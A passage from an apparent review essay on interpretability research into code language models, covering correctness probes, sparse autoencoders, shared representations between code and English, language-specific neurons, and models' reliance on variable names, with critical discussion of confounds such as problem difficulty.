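Each θ_i is a learned threshold. If all the thresholds are 1 and z is (0.4, 2.5, −1), then a is (0, 2.5, 0), and the rebuilt state is 2.5 times the second feature's direction plus the offset. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term rewards an accurate copy, the second rewards using few features, and λ sets the balance between them. The formula doesn't require a feature to match a human concept. The dictionary also isn't unique. Paulo and Belrose report, in a 2025 paper cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

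Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, used existing autoencoders for Google's small Gemma-2-2b model. They gave the model basic Python problems with three tests each and searched all 26 layers for features whose activity differed most between problems it solved and problems it failed. They measured this activity at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote any code.

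The best feature for predicting failure had an F1 score of 0.821, compared with 0.504 for the best feature for predicting success. F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of actual cases found. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that models represent incorrect code as an anomaly but have no comparable representation of correct code.

A simpler explanation is that Gemma solved only 29.9 per cent of the problems. Predicting failure for every program would be right 70.1 per cent of the time and catch every failure, for an F1 of 0.82. The failure feature does no better. Predicting success every time would give an F1 of 0.46, and the success feature beats its baseline by slightly more than the failure feature does. Both features have an AUROC of about 0.6, which suggests that they are about equally weak.

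Tahimic and Cheng also steered the model with a feature that was active more often when the model succeeded. This fixed 4.04 per cent of the incorrect programs and broke 14.66 per cent of the correct ones. At Gemma's pass rate, steering every program would lower the share of correct programs by about 1.5 percentage points.

When they changed the model's weights so that it could no longer write along this direction, 83.6 per cent of the correct programs broke, compared with 19.0 per cent for a control feature. The model often produced only comments or nothing at all. Its ability to write code evidently depends on the direction, but this doesn't mean that the direction represents correctness. The feature mostly promotes spaces, tabs and comment signs, so it may have more to do with laying out a program.

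### The problem or the program

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested whether a linear probe could predict if a Qwen model's first attempt at a problem would pass, before the model wrote any code. On 444 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks, a probe on the prompt's last token reached an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. The probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states, so it wasn't just detecting long problems. It couldn't have been detecting bugs, since no code existed yet, but it may have been detecting how hard the problems were.

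A probe that detects only how difficult a problem is can appear to detect whether a program is correct. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem, of which nine pass, and ten for a hard problem, of which one passes. A probe that gives every program for the easy problem a score of 1 and every program for the hard one a score of 0 has an AUROC of 0.90, with ties counting half, even though it can't distinguish between programs for the same problem.

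Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, measured how much of a probe's success comes from this. They had two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, write up to ten programs per problem. Each model then judged its own programs with a single "Yes" or "No". The researchers trained one probe on hidden states from this judgement and another on hidden states from the end of the problem, before the model had written any code:

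| Model and hidden state | All programs | Programs for the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, judgement | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| Qwen3-Coder, end of the problem | 0.891 | 0.514 |
| gpt-oss, judgement | 0.851 | 0.772 |
| gpt-oss, end of the problem | 0.720 | 0.524 |

For Qwen3-Coder, almost all of the probe's success comes from information about the problem. For gpt-oss, though, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.772 within a problem, which can't come from the problem's difficulty. That figure fell to 0.609 when Campos and colleagues tested the probe on programs in a language it hadn't been trained on.

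### The program and the verdict on it

Campos and colleagues distinguish whether a program is correct from whether the model's verdict on it is correct. For example, a model that rejects a faulty program has given a correct verdict. The models' verdicts were of mediocre accuracy, with balanced accuracies between 57 and 74 per cent, so it would be useful to know when to trust them.

The researchers compared six ways of predicting one or both of these outcomes. The cheapest is confidence, the probability that the model gives its answer. Another is an ordinary linear probe. A third, the value probe, uses only the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. To find this part, they learned six directions, the columns of a matrix R, and swapped the hidden state's content along them between two runs:

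h̃ = h_b + RRᵀ(h_s − h_b)

Here h_b is the state from the run they altered, and h_s is the state from the other run. They adjusted R until the altered run produced the other run's verdict.

The next table shows what happened when the researchers trained the predictors on programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested them on another of these languages. The first AUROC in each cell is for the same language and the second for a new one:

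| Model and target | Confidence | Linear probe | Value probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, program | 0.759 → 0.755 | 0.878 → 0.790 | 0.861 → 0.810 |
| gpt-oss, program | 0.696 → 0.691 | 0.859 → 0.693 | 0.846 → 0.666 |
| Qwen3-Coder, verdict | 0.644 → 0.643 | 0.761 → 0.668 | 0.758 → 0.728 |
| gpt-oss, verdict | 0.542 → 0.536 | 0.774 → 0.668 | 0.713 → 0.646 |

The linear probe outperformed confidence on the language it was trained on but lost much of its lead on a new one. The value probe held up best for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, where it beat the best simpler method by 0.042 on average. It had no such advantage for gpt-oss or for predicting whether programs were correct.

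Verdicts were harder to predict on a new benchmark. When Campos and colleagues trained a linear probe for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts on LiveCodeBench and tested it on BigCodeBench, its AUROC fell from 0.699 to 0.480, slightly worse than guessing. The AUROC for program correctness fell from 0.844 to 0.656, close to the 0.688 of a probe trained on BigCodeBench itself. Problem difficulty probably explains this better transfer too. All the methods were weak at ranking programs for the same problem in a new language, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.64.

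In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the content along the six directions produced the intended verdict 91 to 95 per cent of the time. Yet probes on this content could barely predict whether the verdict was right (0.52 to 0.58 in a new language). Changing information inside a model can therefore change its answer even when that information does not show whether the answer is correct.

A model's judgement of its own answer usually matches whether the answer is correct, so a probe trained on correctness may learn to predict the judgement instead. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated the two using questions about mathematics and films. Four models answered each question several times and later judged their answers. Lu then selected the cases in which a model confidently rejected a right answer or endorsed a wrong one. Directions computed from correctness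 labels in one subject tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones in the other subject, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

This test is deliberately harsh. It selects cases where whatever evidence the model used was misleading, so a probe that detects the same evidence will also fail. Lu's result shows that a correctness probe can track what the model treats as correct, but it doesn't show how often this happens on ordinary answers or on code.

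### Agents that work on a program for fifty steps

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs tests over many steps. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* recorded 22,714 runs by two open models on 1,231 tasks from real software projects. After every edit, the study checked whether the program parsed, whether it passed all the tests, whether it failed fewer tests than at the start, and whether it now failed a test that it used to pass.

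Linear probes predicted whether the current program passed all the tests with an AUROC of up to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and up to 0.73 for Laguna-XS.2. The middle layers worked best. The probes' AUROCs dropped fairly little on the benchmark they had not been trained on, where they were between 0.63 and 0.78 for passing all the tests and for failing fewer of them.

They also trained probes to predict the program's state later in the run. For Laguna-XS.2, on a different test set, the AUROC for predicting whether the program would pass all the tests started at 0.77 and 0.82 on the two benchmarks and fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 when predicting 25 steps ahead. The researchers call this a programming horizon, meaning that the agent's hidden states carry information about programs it hasn't written yet.

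The result could have simpler explanations. The median run had 52 steps but only two edits, and a program keeps its label until the next edit, so the program 25 steps later will often be the same as the current one. Some tasks are also easier than others throughout, and a probe might be detecting that difficulty. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50, but shuffling removes the link to difficulty along with the link to the program, so this control can't separate the two. And because agents read the results of the tests they run, a probe might detect an error message that is already in the text. Two useful baselines would be a prediction that the program won't change and a probe on the task description alone. The researchers stress that they haven't shown that the agents use any of this information.

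### Taking difficulty and familiarity away

One way to rule out the difficulty of the problem as an explanation is to compare lines within a program known to be wrong, since the difficulty is the same for every line. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, used hidden states to rank the lines of such programs by how likely they were to contain the fault. In the best setting, the top three lines included the point of failure 81 per cent of the time. This result is less impressive if the programs were short, because three lines picked at random from a ten-line program would include a single faulty line 30 per cent of the time. Predicting faulty lines was much harder when correct programs were mixed in.

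Familiarity is another possible explanation. Bugs often make code unusual, and a model trained to predict code can probably detect that. Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the bug by making one small change to a correct program, such as replacing `a + b` with `a - b`, and keeping the result only if it failed the tests. On BigCodeBench, a direction computed from these pairs of correct and altered programs was good at separating other pairs of the same kind. But it didn't help pick out the correct program among those in the original benchmark, which may be because it reflects what artificial bugs look like.

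A fairer test would keep the code the same and change the request. Take the programs `sorted(numbers)` and `sorted(numbers, reverse=True)`, and pair each with a request for ascending order and a request for descending order. Each program is correct for one request and wrong for the other. Now suppose that a probe's score is just the familiarity of the code plus the easiness of the request:

score = f(code) + g(request)

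The scores of the two correct pairs then add up to the same total as the scores of the two incorrect pairs, whatever f and g are, so such a probe can't score both correct pairs above both incorrect ones. A probe that did so across many sets of programs would have to respond to the relation between the code and the request. The researchers would still need to choose the wording so that the probe couldn't identify the correct pairs from matching words, such as "reverse".

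## Whether code and ordinary language share representations

To judge whether a program does what someone wanted, a model has to relate a request in ordinary language to code. That would be easier if phrases such as "largest first" and code such as `reverse=True` produced similar hidden states. The similarity would also help researchers, because a tool that detects a concept in English sentences might then detect it in Python.

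### The semantic hub hypothesis

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed that a language model represents inputs with the same meaning in similar ways, whether they are sentences, sums, code, images or sounds. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one brain region combines information from the separate systems for sight, hearing and other senses.

The hypothesis has two parts. Let M(w) be the hidden state at the last token of an input w. Take an input w₁, an input w₂ with the same meaning in another form, and an input u in that other form with an unrelated meaning. The first part says that

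sim(M(w₁), M(w₂)) > sim(M(w₁), M(u))

where sim is the cosine similarity. For example, "5+3" should be closer to "five plus three" than to "two plus two". This is a modest requirement. Matching inputs only have to be more alike than mismatched ones, and a number or name that occurs in both could be enough.

The second part says that the most common form in the training text, usually English, anchors the shared space. Suppose that the next token of some Python code is t, and that t* is an English word for the same continuation. Then in the middle layers

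u_t* · M(w) > u_t · M(w)

where u_t is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. In other words, the logit lens should rank the English word above the code that actually follows. Wendler and colleagues had found this pattern when Llama 2 translated French into Chinese.

Wu and colleagues first tested the hypothesis on 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. In all four of their models, translations had more similar representations than mismatched sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers. The anchor language depended on the training text. With Chinese input, the lens favoured English words in Llama 3 from about layer 17 to layer 31. With English input, it favoured Chinese words in Baichuan-2, whose training text is mainly Chinese. BLOOM has no dominant language, and the lens did not clearly favour any, but its translations also had similar representations, so a shared space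 doesn't need an anchor.

As expected, the representations of "5+3" and "five plus three" are similar, because numerals and number words have similar vectors to begin with. But sums with the same value and no number in common, such as "5+3" and "two plus six", were also more similar on average than sums with different values. The evidence for an English anchor was weaker. Just before Llama 3 completed a sum, the number word and the numeral were about equally probable until layer 25, after which the numeral dominated.

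Wu and colleagues also found support for the hypothesis using a logical notation that looks a little like code. The notation for "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" includes `sell.agent(x1, Eleanor)` and `sell.recipient(x1, Evelyn)`. As a control, they swapped the two names, which kept the same words but made Evelyn the seller. Sentences were still more similar to the correct notation than to the swapped version, except in BLOOM, which did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the similarity depends partly on who did what, not only on shared words.

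### English words and Python code

The natural test for code would be to compare the representations of functions with those of their descriptions. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that the correspondence between the two is often "too abstract and non-exact to manifest as similar representations". For code, they therefore tested only the second part of the hypothesis, using Llama 2 and a collection of short Python programs.

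After the last comma in `[1.0, 2.0,` a Python list continues with another value, while an English sentence might continue with "and". At 6,923 such commas, the logit lens generally gave "and" a higher probability in the middle layers than the actual next token, and higher than "or" or "not". For 540 arguments in function calls, the hidden states up to the middle layers were closer to the argument's name, such as "end" in `range(start, end)`, than to the expression the program passed.

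Both results have simpler explanations. "And" often follows a comma in English, probably more often than "or" or "not", so the lens may have picked up a general association with commas. Argument names are as much Python as English, since they occur in function definitions and documentation.

To test whether models use the shared space, Wu and colleagues altered hidden states in sums such as "4=1+3". They changed the state at the plus sign using the difference between the states for "three" and "two" in English sentences. At the most effective strength of this change, the model completed over 90 per cent of the 846 sums in the form "4=1+2+1". The switch from 3 to 2 suggests that numerals and number words share a representation at this point. The final "+1" adds little evidence for this, because the model had already produced the 2 and could use it to complete the sum correctly.

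In an experiment on code, researchers chose 159 calls of the form `range(n)`. They took the vectors for "start" and "end" from the unembedding matrix and added the difference between them to the hidden state at the opening bracket. Up to 67 per cent of the calls became `range(0, n)`. English words can therefore steer the Python code a model writes, but this intervention did not change what the program does, because `range(n)` and `range(0, n)` produce the same numbers.

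### Keywords from other programming languages

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended this work from Python to seven programming languages. The researchers had CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B translate snippets from one language into another. They applied the logit lens at every layer to check whether the ten most probable tokens were English words or keywords from any of 22 programming languages.

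In one case, CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, which writes a range of numbers with two dots. In the middle layers, the lens showed words such as "range", "until" and "interval", which are not keywords in Java or Rust but occur in English or other programming languages. Across all translations, English words and keywords had almost no probability in the first half of the network. Their probability rose from about layer 15 and stayed above that of the correct token until later layers. English was the most probable, followed by the programming languages as a group. Among these, the output language came first, followed by languages such as C++ and C#.

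This ranking partly reflects the word lists. English has far more words than any programming language has keywords, and C++ and C# have some of the largest keyword sets. The lists also overlap, since `if`, `for`, `while` and `return` are English words. In the second half of CodeLlama's layers, a growing share of the English words were also keywords. The result is consistent with a shared space, but it doesn't settle whether that space is centred on English or on a mixture of programming languages.

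Kargaran and colleagues also measured how often a snippet was closer to its translation than to any other snippet. The rate rose through most of the network, to about 0.9 just before the last layer, and C# matched the other languages best overall. However, the snippets came from a website whose programs use the same variable names, and usually the same comments, in every language, so matching the names alone might give a high score.

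### Neurons for one programming language

If languages share most of a model's machinery, few of its neurons should matter for only one of them. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a feed-forward block computes on the way to its output, and it is active when that number is above zero. To find language-specific neurons, Kargaran and colleagues used a measure called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. For each neuron, they found the share of tokens in each language z on which it is active, then rescaled these shares to add up to one. If p_z is the rescaled share,

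LAPE = −Σ p_z log p_z

where the sum runs over the languages. A low score means that the neuron is active mainly in one or two languages. Here are three invented neurons and their scores:

| Active on Rust tokens (%) | On Java tokens (%) | On C# tokens (%) | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 5 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 60 | 60 | 0.83 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 1.10 |

The neuron in the first row is a good candidate for a Rust-specific neuron. The one in the second row responds to both Java and C#, so switching it off would harm the model's performance on both.

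Kargaran's team used LAPE to select neurons for each of eleven programming languages and English, then switched off each set. In Llama 3.1, this usually hurt the model's prediction of the intended language more than its prediction of the others. The difference was much less clear for Java and C#, the two languages that aligned best with the others. In CodeLlama, the effect was clear only for English. Some neurons therefore matter for English prose but hardly at all for code, which limits how much the two share.

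Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, argue that LAPE finds the wrong neurons, because a neuron can be active without having much effect on the output. Their own score also takes the effect into account:

PLS = average of |a| × |∂loss/∂a|

Here a is the neuron's activation, and the derivative estimates how much a small change in it would affect the model's prediction error on code in that language. A neuron counts as specific to a language if its score there is at least 1.5 times its score in any other. Yin and colleagues set the neurons for each language to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and gave the model three attempts at each of a set of programming problems. The table shows the percentage it solved in the language whose neurons they removed:

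| Language | Nothing removed | LAPE neurons | PLS neurons | Random neurons (as many as PLS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 47.6 | 45.9 | 6.7 | 31.1 |
| Java | 49.4 | 51.5 | 27.4 | 51.2 |
| Python | 46.3 | 42.8 | 7.9 | 37.8 |
| Go | 34.8 | 33.9 | 4.3 | 32.9 |
| JavaScript | 40.9 | 47.1 | 23.2 | 40.2 |

Removing the LAPE neurons for Java or JavaScript improved the model's results in those languages. The PLS neurons matter more, but they aren't always specific to one language. Removing the Python neurons also cut the JavaScript score from 40.9 to 9.2 per cent. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, removing them barely affected JavaScript.

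The two studies disagree most about Java. Yin and colleagues found 1,008 neurons whose removal harmed Java and left the other languages mostly intact, while Kargaran's team could hardly separate Java from related languages. The better score and the choice of languages may each explain part of this. Yin's team didn't test C#, so a neuron that serves both Java and C# would look specific to Java.

Yin and colleagues also identify "concept layers", where programs that do the same thing have similar hidden states even if they use different variable names or languages. These layers, 8 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, are also where a linear probe is worst at recovering each token's grammatical role. In the same model, Kargaran's team found that alignment kept rising almost to the last layer, and that English words and keywords became prominent only from about layer 15.

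The measures differ enough to account for this. The logit lens may miss a concept at a layer as early as 10. Yin's team averaged the similarity of matching programs, which would also be high in a layer where all programs have similar representations. Kargaran's team instead compared matching programs with mismatched ones.

Better evidence for concept layers comes from a test that used the similarity of hidden states to judge whether two programs do the same thing. Layer 9 gave an F1 score of 0.823, compared with 0.684 when the researchers asked the model directly. (If half of the pairs matched, answering "yes" every time would score 0.67.) But these experiments compare programs only with other programs, so they don't show that the same layers represent an English description in the same way.

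### How the search affects the answer

Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, show how much such findings can depend on the method. They looked for the components that make a model write Rust, C# or PHP instead of Python. Their prompts ended just after a comment naming the language, where the model had to choose a keyword such as `fn` or `def`. They measured the preference as

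Δ = total probability of typical target-language tokens − total probability of typical Python tokens

The researchers ranked attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks by how much removing each one lowered Δ. They kept the top 12 or 40 and searched these for a smaller set that could move a Python prompt towards the target language. They counted a set as specific if it did this better than random sets of the same size. When they kept 12 components, they found a specific set in 1 of 15 combinations of model and language. When they kept 40, they found one in 6. CodeLlama with Rust was the only combination where they found one both times.

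The choice of prompts mattered even more. With the special prompts, Δ differed by about 1.6, out of a possible 2, between a target-language prompt and its Python counterpart. With ordinary programs, the difference fell to about 0.01, because those texts ended at points where neither language called for a keyword. In 45 tests with the special prompts, copying the components' values into a Python prompt reversed the preference twice. Steering made a target-language token the most probable one in nine cases, mostly at strengths that can damage the output.

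These results don't contradict those of Yin and colleagues, who studied hundreds or thousands of single neurons. A single feed-forward block contains thousands. But Yin's team also had to choose cut-offs, and different ones might change which languages appear to have their own neurons. Kumar and colleagues recommend reporting results for a range of budgets, and it would be useful to do the same with the cut-offs for neurons.

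### The same sum in symbols, words and Python

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared ordinary language and code more directly by giving three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. Accuracy differed greatly between the forms. The 8-billion-parameter model got 97 per cent of multiplications right in code, 75 per cent in symbols and 65 per cent in words.

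To see whether the model uses the same neurons for all three forms, the researchers ranked neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, separately for each form. They estimated the effects with attribution patching, then checked the top candidates with real patching. The three lists overlapped most when they included only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. For addition and subtraction, keeping 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer and setting the other late neurons to their averages preserved nearly all the signal for the correct answer. Removing the shared neurons did far more damage than removing random ones.

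Naganna and colleagues then looked at calculations the model got right in one form and wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. Doing the same with random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that most failures come from different activity in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits.

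A simpler explanation for the transfer is that the copied neurons may have carried a finished answer from one run into the other. They came from layer 16 and above, and probes could usually recover the answer from layer 19 onwards. The researchers also labelled the patterns each neuron responds to. For addition in symbols, about four-fifths of the labels concern the result, such as its range or its digits, rather than the numbers being added. On average, only 31 per cent of the shared neurons had exactly the same labels in all three forms, although the labels overlapped substantially.

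The experiments therefore show that the model uses many of the same neurons to produce a numerical answer from words, symbols or code, but not that it reaches the answer in the same way each time. Naganna and colleagues didn't examine the attention heads. They cite earlier work in which the heads that carry the numbers to the end of a simple prompt were not enough for word problems or code.

### Changing what a program should compute

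In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested whether models represent what a program does separately from the programming language it is written in. Each prompt described a task in ordinary language, named a programming language and ended with the same closing text. After the model processed the prompt, the researchers blocked its access to the description, so it had to write the program from what it had stored at the closing text. The strongest of 26 models still solved many of the tasks.

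Their hypothesis is that this stored state Z is roughly a sum:

Z ≈ Z₀ + function + language + strategy

Here Z₀ is common to all tasks, and the strategy is either a loop or recursion. Suppose that a prompt asks for the sum of a number's digits in Java, and the researchers want the product instead. They take the stored states for both tasks in Rust and subtract one from the other:

(Z₀ + product + Rust) − (Z₀ + sum + Rust) = product − sum

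They do the same in other languages, average the differences and add the result to the Java state. If the hypothesis is right, the model should write a Java program for the product, even though none of the differences came from a prompt about Java.

This generally worked in the four models the researchers chose, and nearly as well as using vectors from the same language. It also worked when the prompt specified neither a function nor a language and the researchers supplied both. Changing function, language and strategy at once was much harder. The method failed in Pythia-6.9b, an older model with little training on code.

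The tests covered only four tasks, which the models could already solve without access to the description. The descriptions also had identical wording in every language, which Christensen and colleagues say probably helped. The vectors may therefore represent a phrase in the prompt as much as a computation.

In a second experiment, the model read one example program, and the researchers moved the stored state into a prompt that named another programming language but contained no example. The model could then write the program in many other languages. To check whether the state was just a copy of the example, the researchers repeated the test within one language. With the example in the prompt, Gemma-4-31B reproduced it exactly in 39 of 40 cases. From the stored state alone, it wrote a correct program in 32 cases, none of them identical to the example. RWKV-7, a recurrent model, still reproduced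 the example from its stored state in 35 of 40 cases, so that state may well contain a copy.

Stored states can therefore encode a task given as either a description or a program. To test whether the two share a representation, researchers could compute the difference between the states produced by descriptions of "sum" and "product", then add it to a state produced by a program.

### Moving a probe from code to text

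The most direct test of transfer is to train a probe on one kind of input and apply it unchanged to the other. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) trained a probe on a small code model's hidden states to predict which parts of programs written by GPT-4o would need repair. They then applied the same probe to 1,200 answers in ordinary language, some of which contained hallucinations (plausible but false statements).

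The probe distinguished good answers from hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.72. Its probabilities were overconfident, and even after the researchers rescaled them on text, their squared error was only 7 per cent lower than from always predicting the average rate. Probes on higher layers transferred less well.

An AUROC of 0.72 without any training on text shows real transfer, but the probe may be detecting unfamiliar text rather than falsehood, as with bugs in code. Comparing the probe's scores with the probability the model assigns to each answer would help settle this. Other work, such as *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (2025), transfers correctness probes only between programming languages.

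None of these studies trained a probe on ordinary text and applied it unchanged to code. Naganna and colleagues had the data to do this for arithmetic, but trained a separate probe for each form. The logit lens works on both text and code, but this doesn't test transfer because the model learned the unembedding matrix from both.

The evidence that code and ordinary language share representations is strongest for numbers and the results of simple sums. It is weaker for individual words and keywords, where it rests mostly on the logit lens. The most direct comparison of whole programs with their descriptions is still the one in the footnote by Wu and colleagues, who often found no similarity.

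## Whether models read what a program does or what its names suggest

Comparisons between programs and their descriptions usually assume that the two match. When they don't, a model has to follow one or the other, and running the program won't show which of them its author meant. Take this function:

```
def f(rows):
    return rows[1:]
```

Two programmers might write the same function, one that returns a list without its first item, for different reasons. One wants to strip the header from a table, and the other wants to discard a sensor's unreliable first reading. Both versions return the same result for every input, so no test run can distinguish them. But if a table has no header, the function deletes a row of data, which is a bug for the first programmer. It isn't a bug for the second, who never wanted to keep the first item. A bug is a difference between what a program does and what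 someone wanted it to do, and most of the evidence of what they wanted is in names, comments and documentation.

*SpecProbe* (Zhang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) describes a real bug in the Java method `appendQuotedString`. According to its documentation, the method consumes a quoted string, so the program's reading position should move forward. In one branch of a faulty version, the position stayed where it was, although the returned text looked right. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to turn documentation into checks that run alongside the program. In methods chosen from known bug fixes, the checks revealed 80 of 726 historical bugs. A failed check shows only that the documentation, the check and the code are inconsistent, and a developer still has to decide which is wrong.

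### Removing the names

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested how much language models depend on names. They renamed the classes, methods and variables in Python programs, left the structure unchanged, and had four models summarise the code. Some programs came from ClassEval, which contains classes like those in everyday software, and others were contest solutions from LiveCodeBench. The median length of a variable name is about eight characters in ClassEval and about two in LiveCodeBench.

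GPT-4o compared each summary with a reference and gave it a score, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. With the original names, the models scored 86 to 88 on whole ClassEval classes, 56 to 66 on single methods and 73 to 88 on LiveCodeBench. The table shows how many points each score changed after the renaming:

| Model | ClassEval, whole class | ClassEval, single methods | LiveCodeBench |
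|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −28.6 | −21.3 | −3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −19.8 | −7.9 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | −15.1 | −6.3 | −5.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −11.0 | −4.3 | −5.2 |

GPT-4o recognised a ClassEval program as the game Minesweeper when the code kept its original names. After renaming, it described line by line how the code updates a grid and neighbouring cells. Such a description can be accurate and still score badly, because the reference describes what the class is for. The drop in scores is unsurprising, since renaming removed much of the evidence about purpose. Scores for contest solutions fell little because the algorithm often reveals the task. For example, the models recognised code that turns a string into a palindrome whatever its variables were called.

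Le and colleagues also had the models predict what programs output, reasoning step by step. Here renaming should make no difference, because the computer ignores what the names mean. They tried four schemes: numbered placeholders (`var1`), look-alike strings made of characters such as "l" and "1", terms from an unrelated field such as medicine, and misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over five runs:

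| Collection and model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alikes | Unrelated terms | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval, GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| ClassEval, Qwen3-Coder | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| ClassEval, DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| ClassEval, Llama 4 | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
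| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, Llama 4 | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Nearly all the scores fell. Le and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised some programs with their outputs and that familiar names helped the models recall them. To check, they changed the inputs so that the old outputs were wrong. GPT-4o still gave the old output for 13 LiveCodeBench samples with the original names, five with look-alike names and two with misleading names. For Llama 4, the counts were nine, five and three. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on LiveCodeBench, and placeholders barely lowered its score there.

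Memorisation probably isn't the whole explanation. If the models were following the meanings of names, misleading names should have lowered scores the most. But on LiveCodeBench, look-alike strings lowered scores more in all four models, perhaps because it is hard to keep track of several variables whose names are all rows of "l" and "1". Le and colleagues also kept only complex programs, which left small samples of 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. One ClassEval program is worth 2.7 points, so several of the smaller drops there amount to one or two programs.

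### Keeping the program and changing the rules

Names aren't the only part of a program with a familiar meaning. Models have also seen "−" used for subtraction countless times. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* presents a benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, that tests whether models can set such habits aside. The prompt contains a program together with a complete set of formal rules for executing it, and the rules may give familiar symbols new meanings. (Jin and Rinard also changed the meanings of operations, but only to train a new probe.)

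A small program shows how the two designs differ:

```
def after_discount(price, discount):
    return price - discount
```

Suppose that a model has to predict the result for 10 and 3. It might rely on the names, or on the usual meaning of "−":

| Version | Correct result | Relying on names | Relying on the usual meaning of "−" |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Renamed `with_fee(price, fee)` | 7 | 13 | 7 |
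| Random names, and a rule that "−" adds | 13 | No answer | 7 |
| Random names, and a new symbol that the rules define as subtraction | 7 | No answer | No answer |

Le and colleagues' renaming experiments correspond to the second row, and PLSemanticsBench corresponds to the last two. A model that ignores names would pass the second test but could still fail the third.

The main part of PLSemanticsBench consists of 162 short programs in a simplified version of C, with random strings as variable names. In the "swapped" condition, "+" and "−" exchange meanings, as do "<" and ">" and several other pairs. In the "new symbols" condition, characters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords. These are some of the results for predicting the final values of all variables, in per cent:

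| Model | No rules given | Standard rules | Swapped | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 75 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning version of Qwen 32B | 84 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

The comparison between the last two columns is the most informative, because a model needs the rules in both conditions but only swapped symbols conflict with what it has learned. The DeepSeek model could apply unfamiliar rules to unfamiliar symbols in 77 per cent of the programs, but could almost never apply them to familiar symbols. Most models had no trouble reading the rules, since they could match individual rules to English descriptions almost perfectly.

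Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, was nearly unaffected, so this weakness isn't inherent to language models. Accuracy also depends on how the rules are written. With swapped symbols, the reasoning model QwQ 32B got 7 per cent of the programs right under rules that spell out every small step, and 71 per cent under a coarser notation. On randomly generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, even Gemini's accuracy fell from 69 per cent to 39 per cent with swapped symbols and to 47 per cent with new ones. The drop was almost as large with new symbols, so habit explains only part of it.

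### Steering attention towards the code that matters

If a model fails on renamed code because it pays attention to the wrong tokens, redirecting its attention should help. Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, tested this on Java programs that they had obfuscated, or made hard to read without changing what they do. Their method, CodeSteer, analyses the program to find the parts that depend on the input and also affect the output. It gives the tokens in those parts a higher priority p. While the model writes its answer, CodeSteer changes the attention A that about a quarter of the heads in some late layers pay to each token k:

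new attention to k = A(k) p(k)^β / Σ_j A(j) p(j)^β

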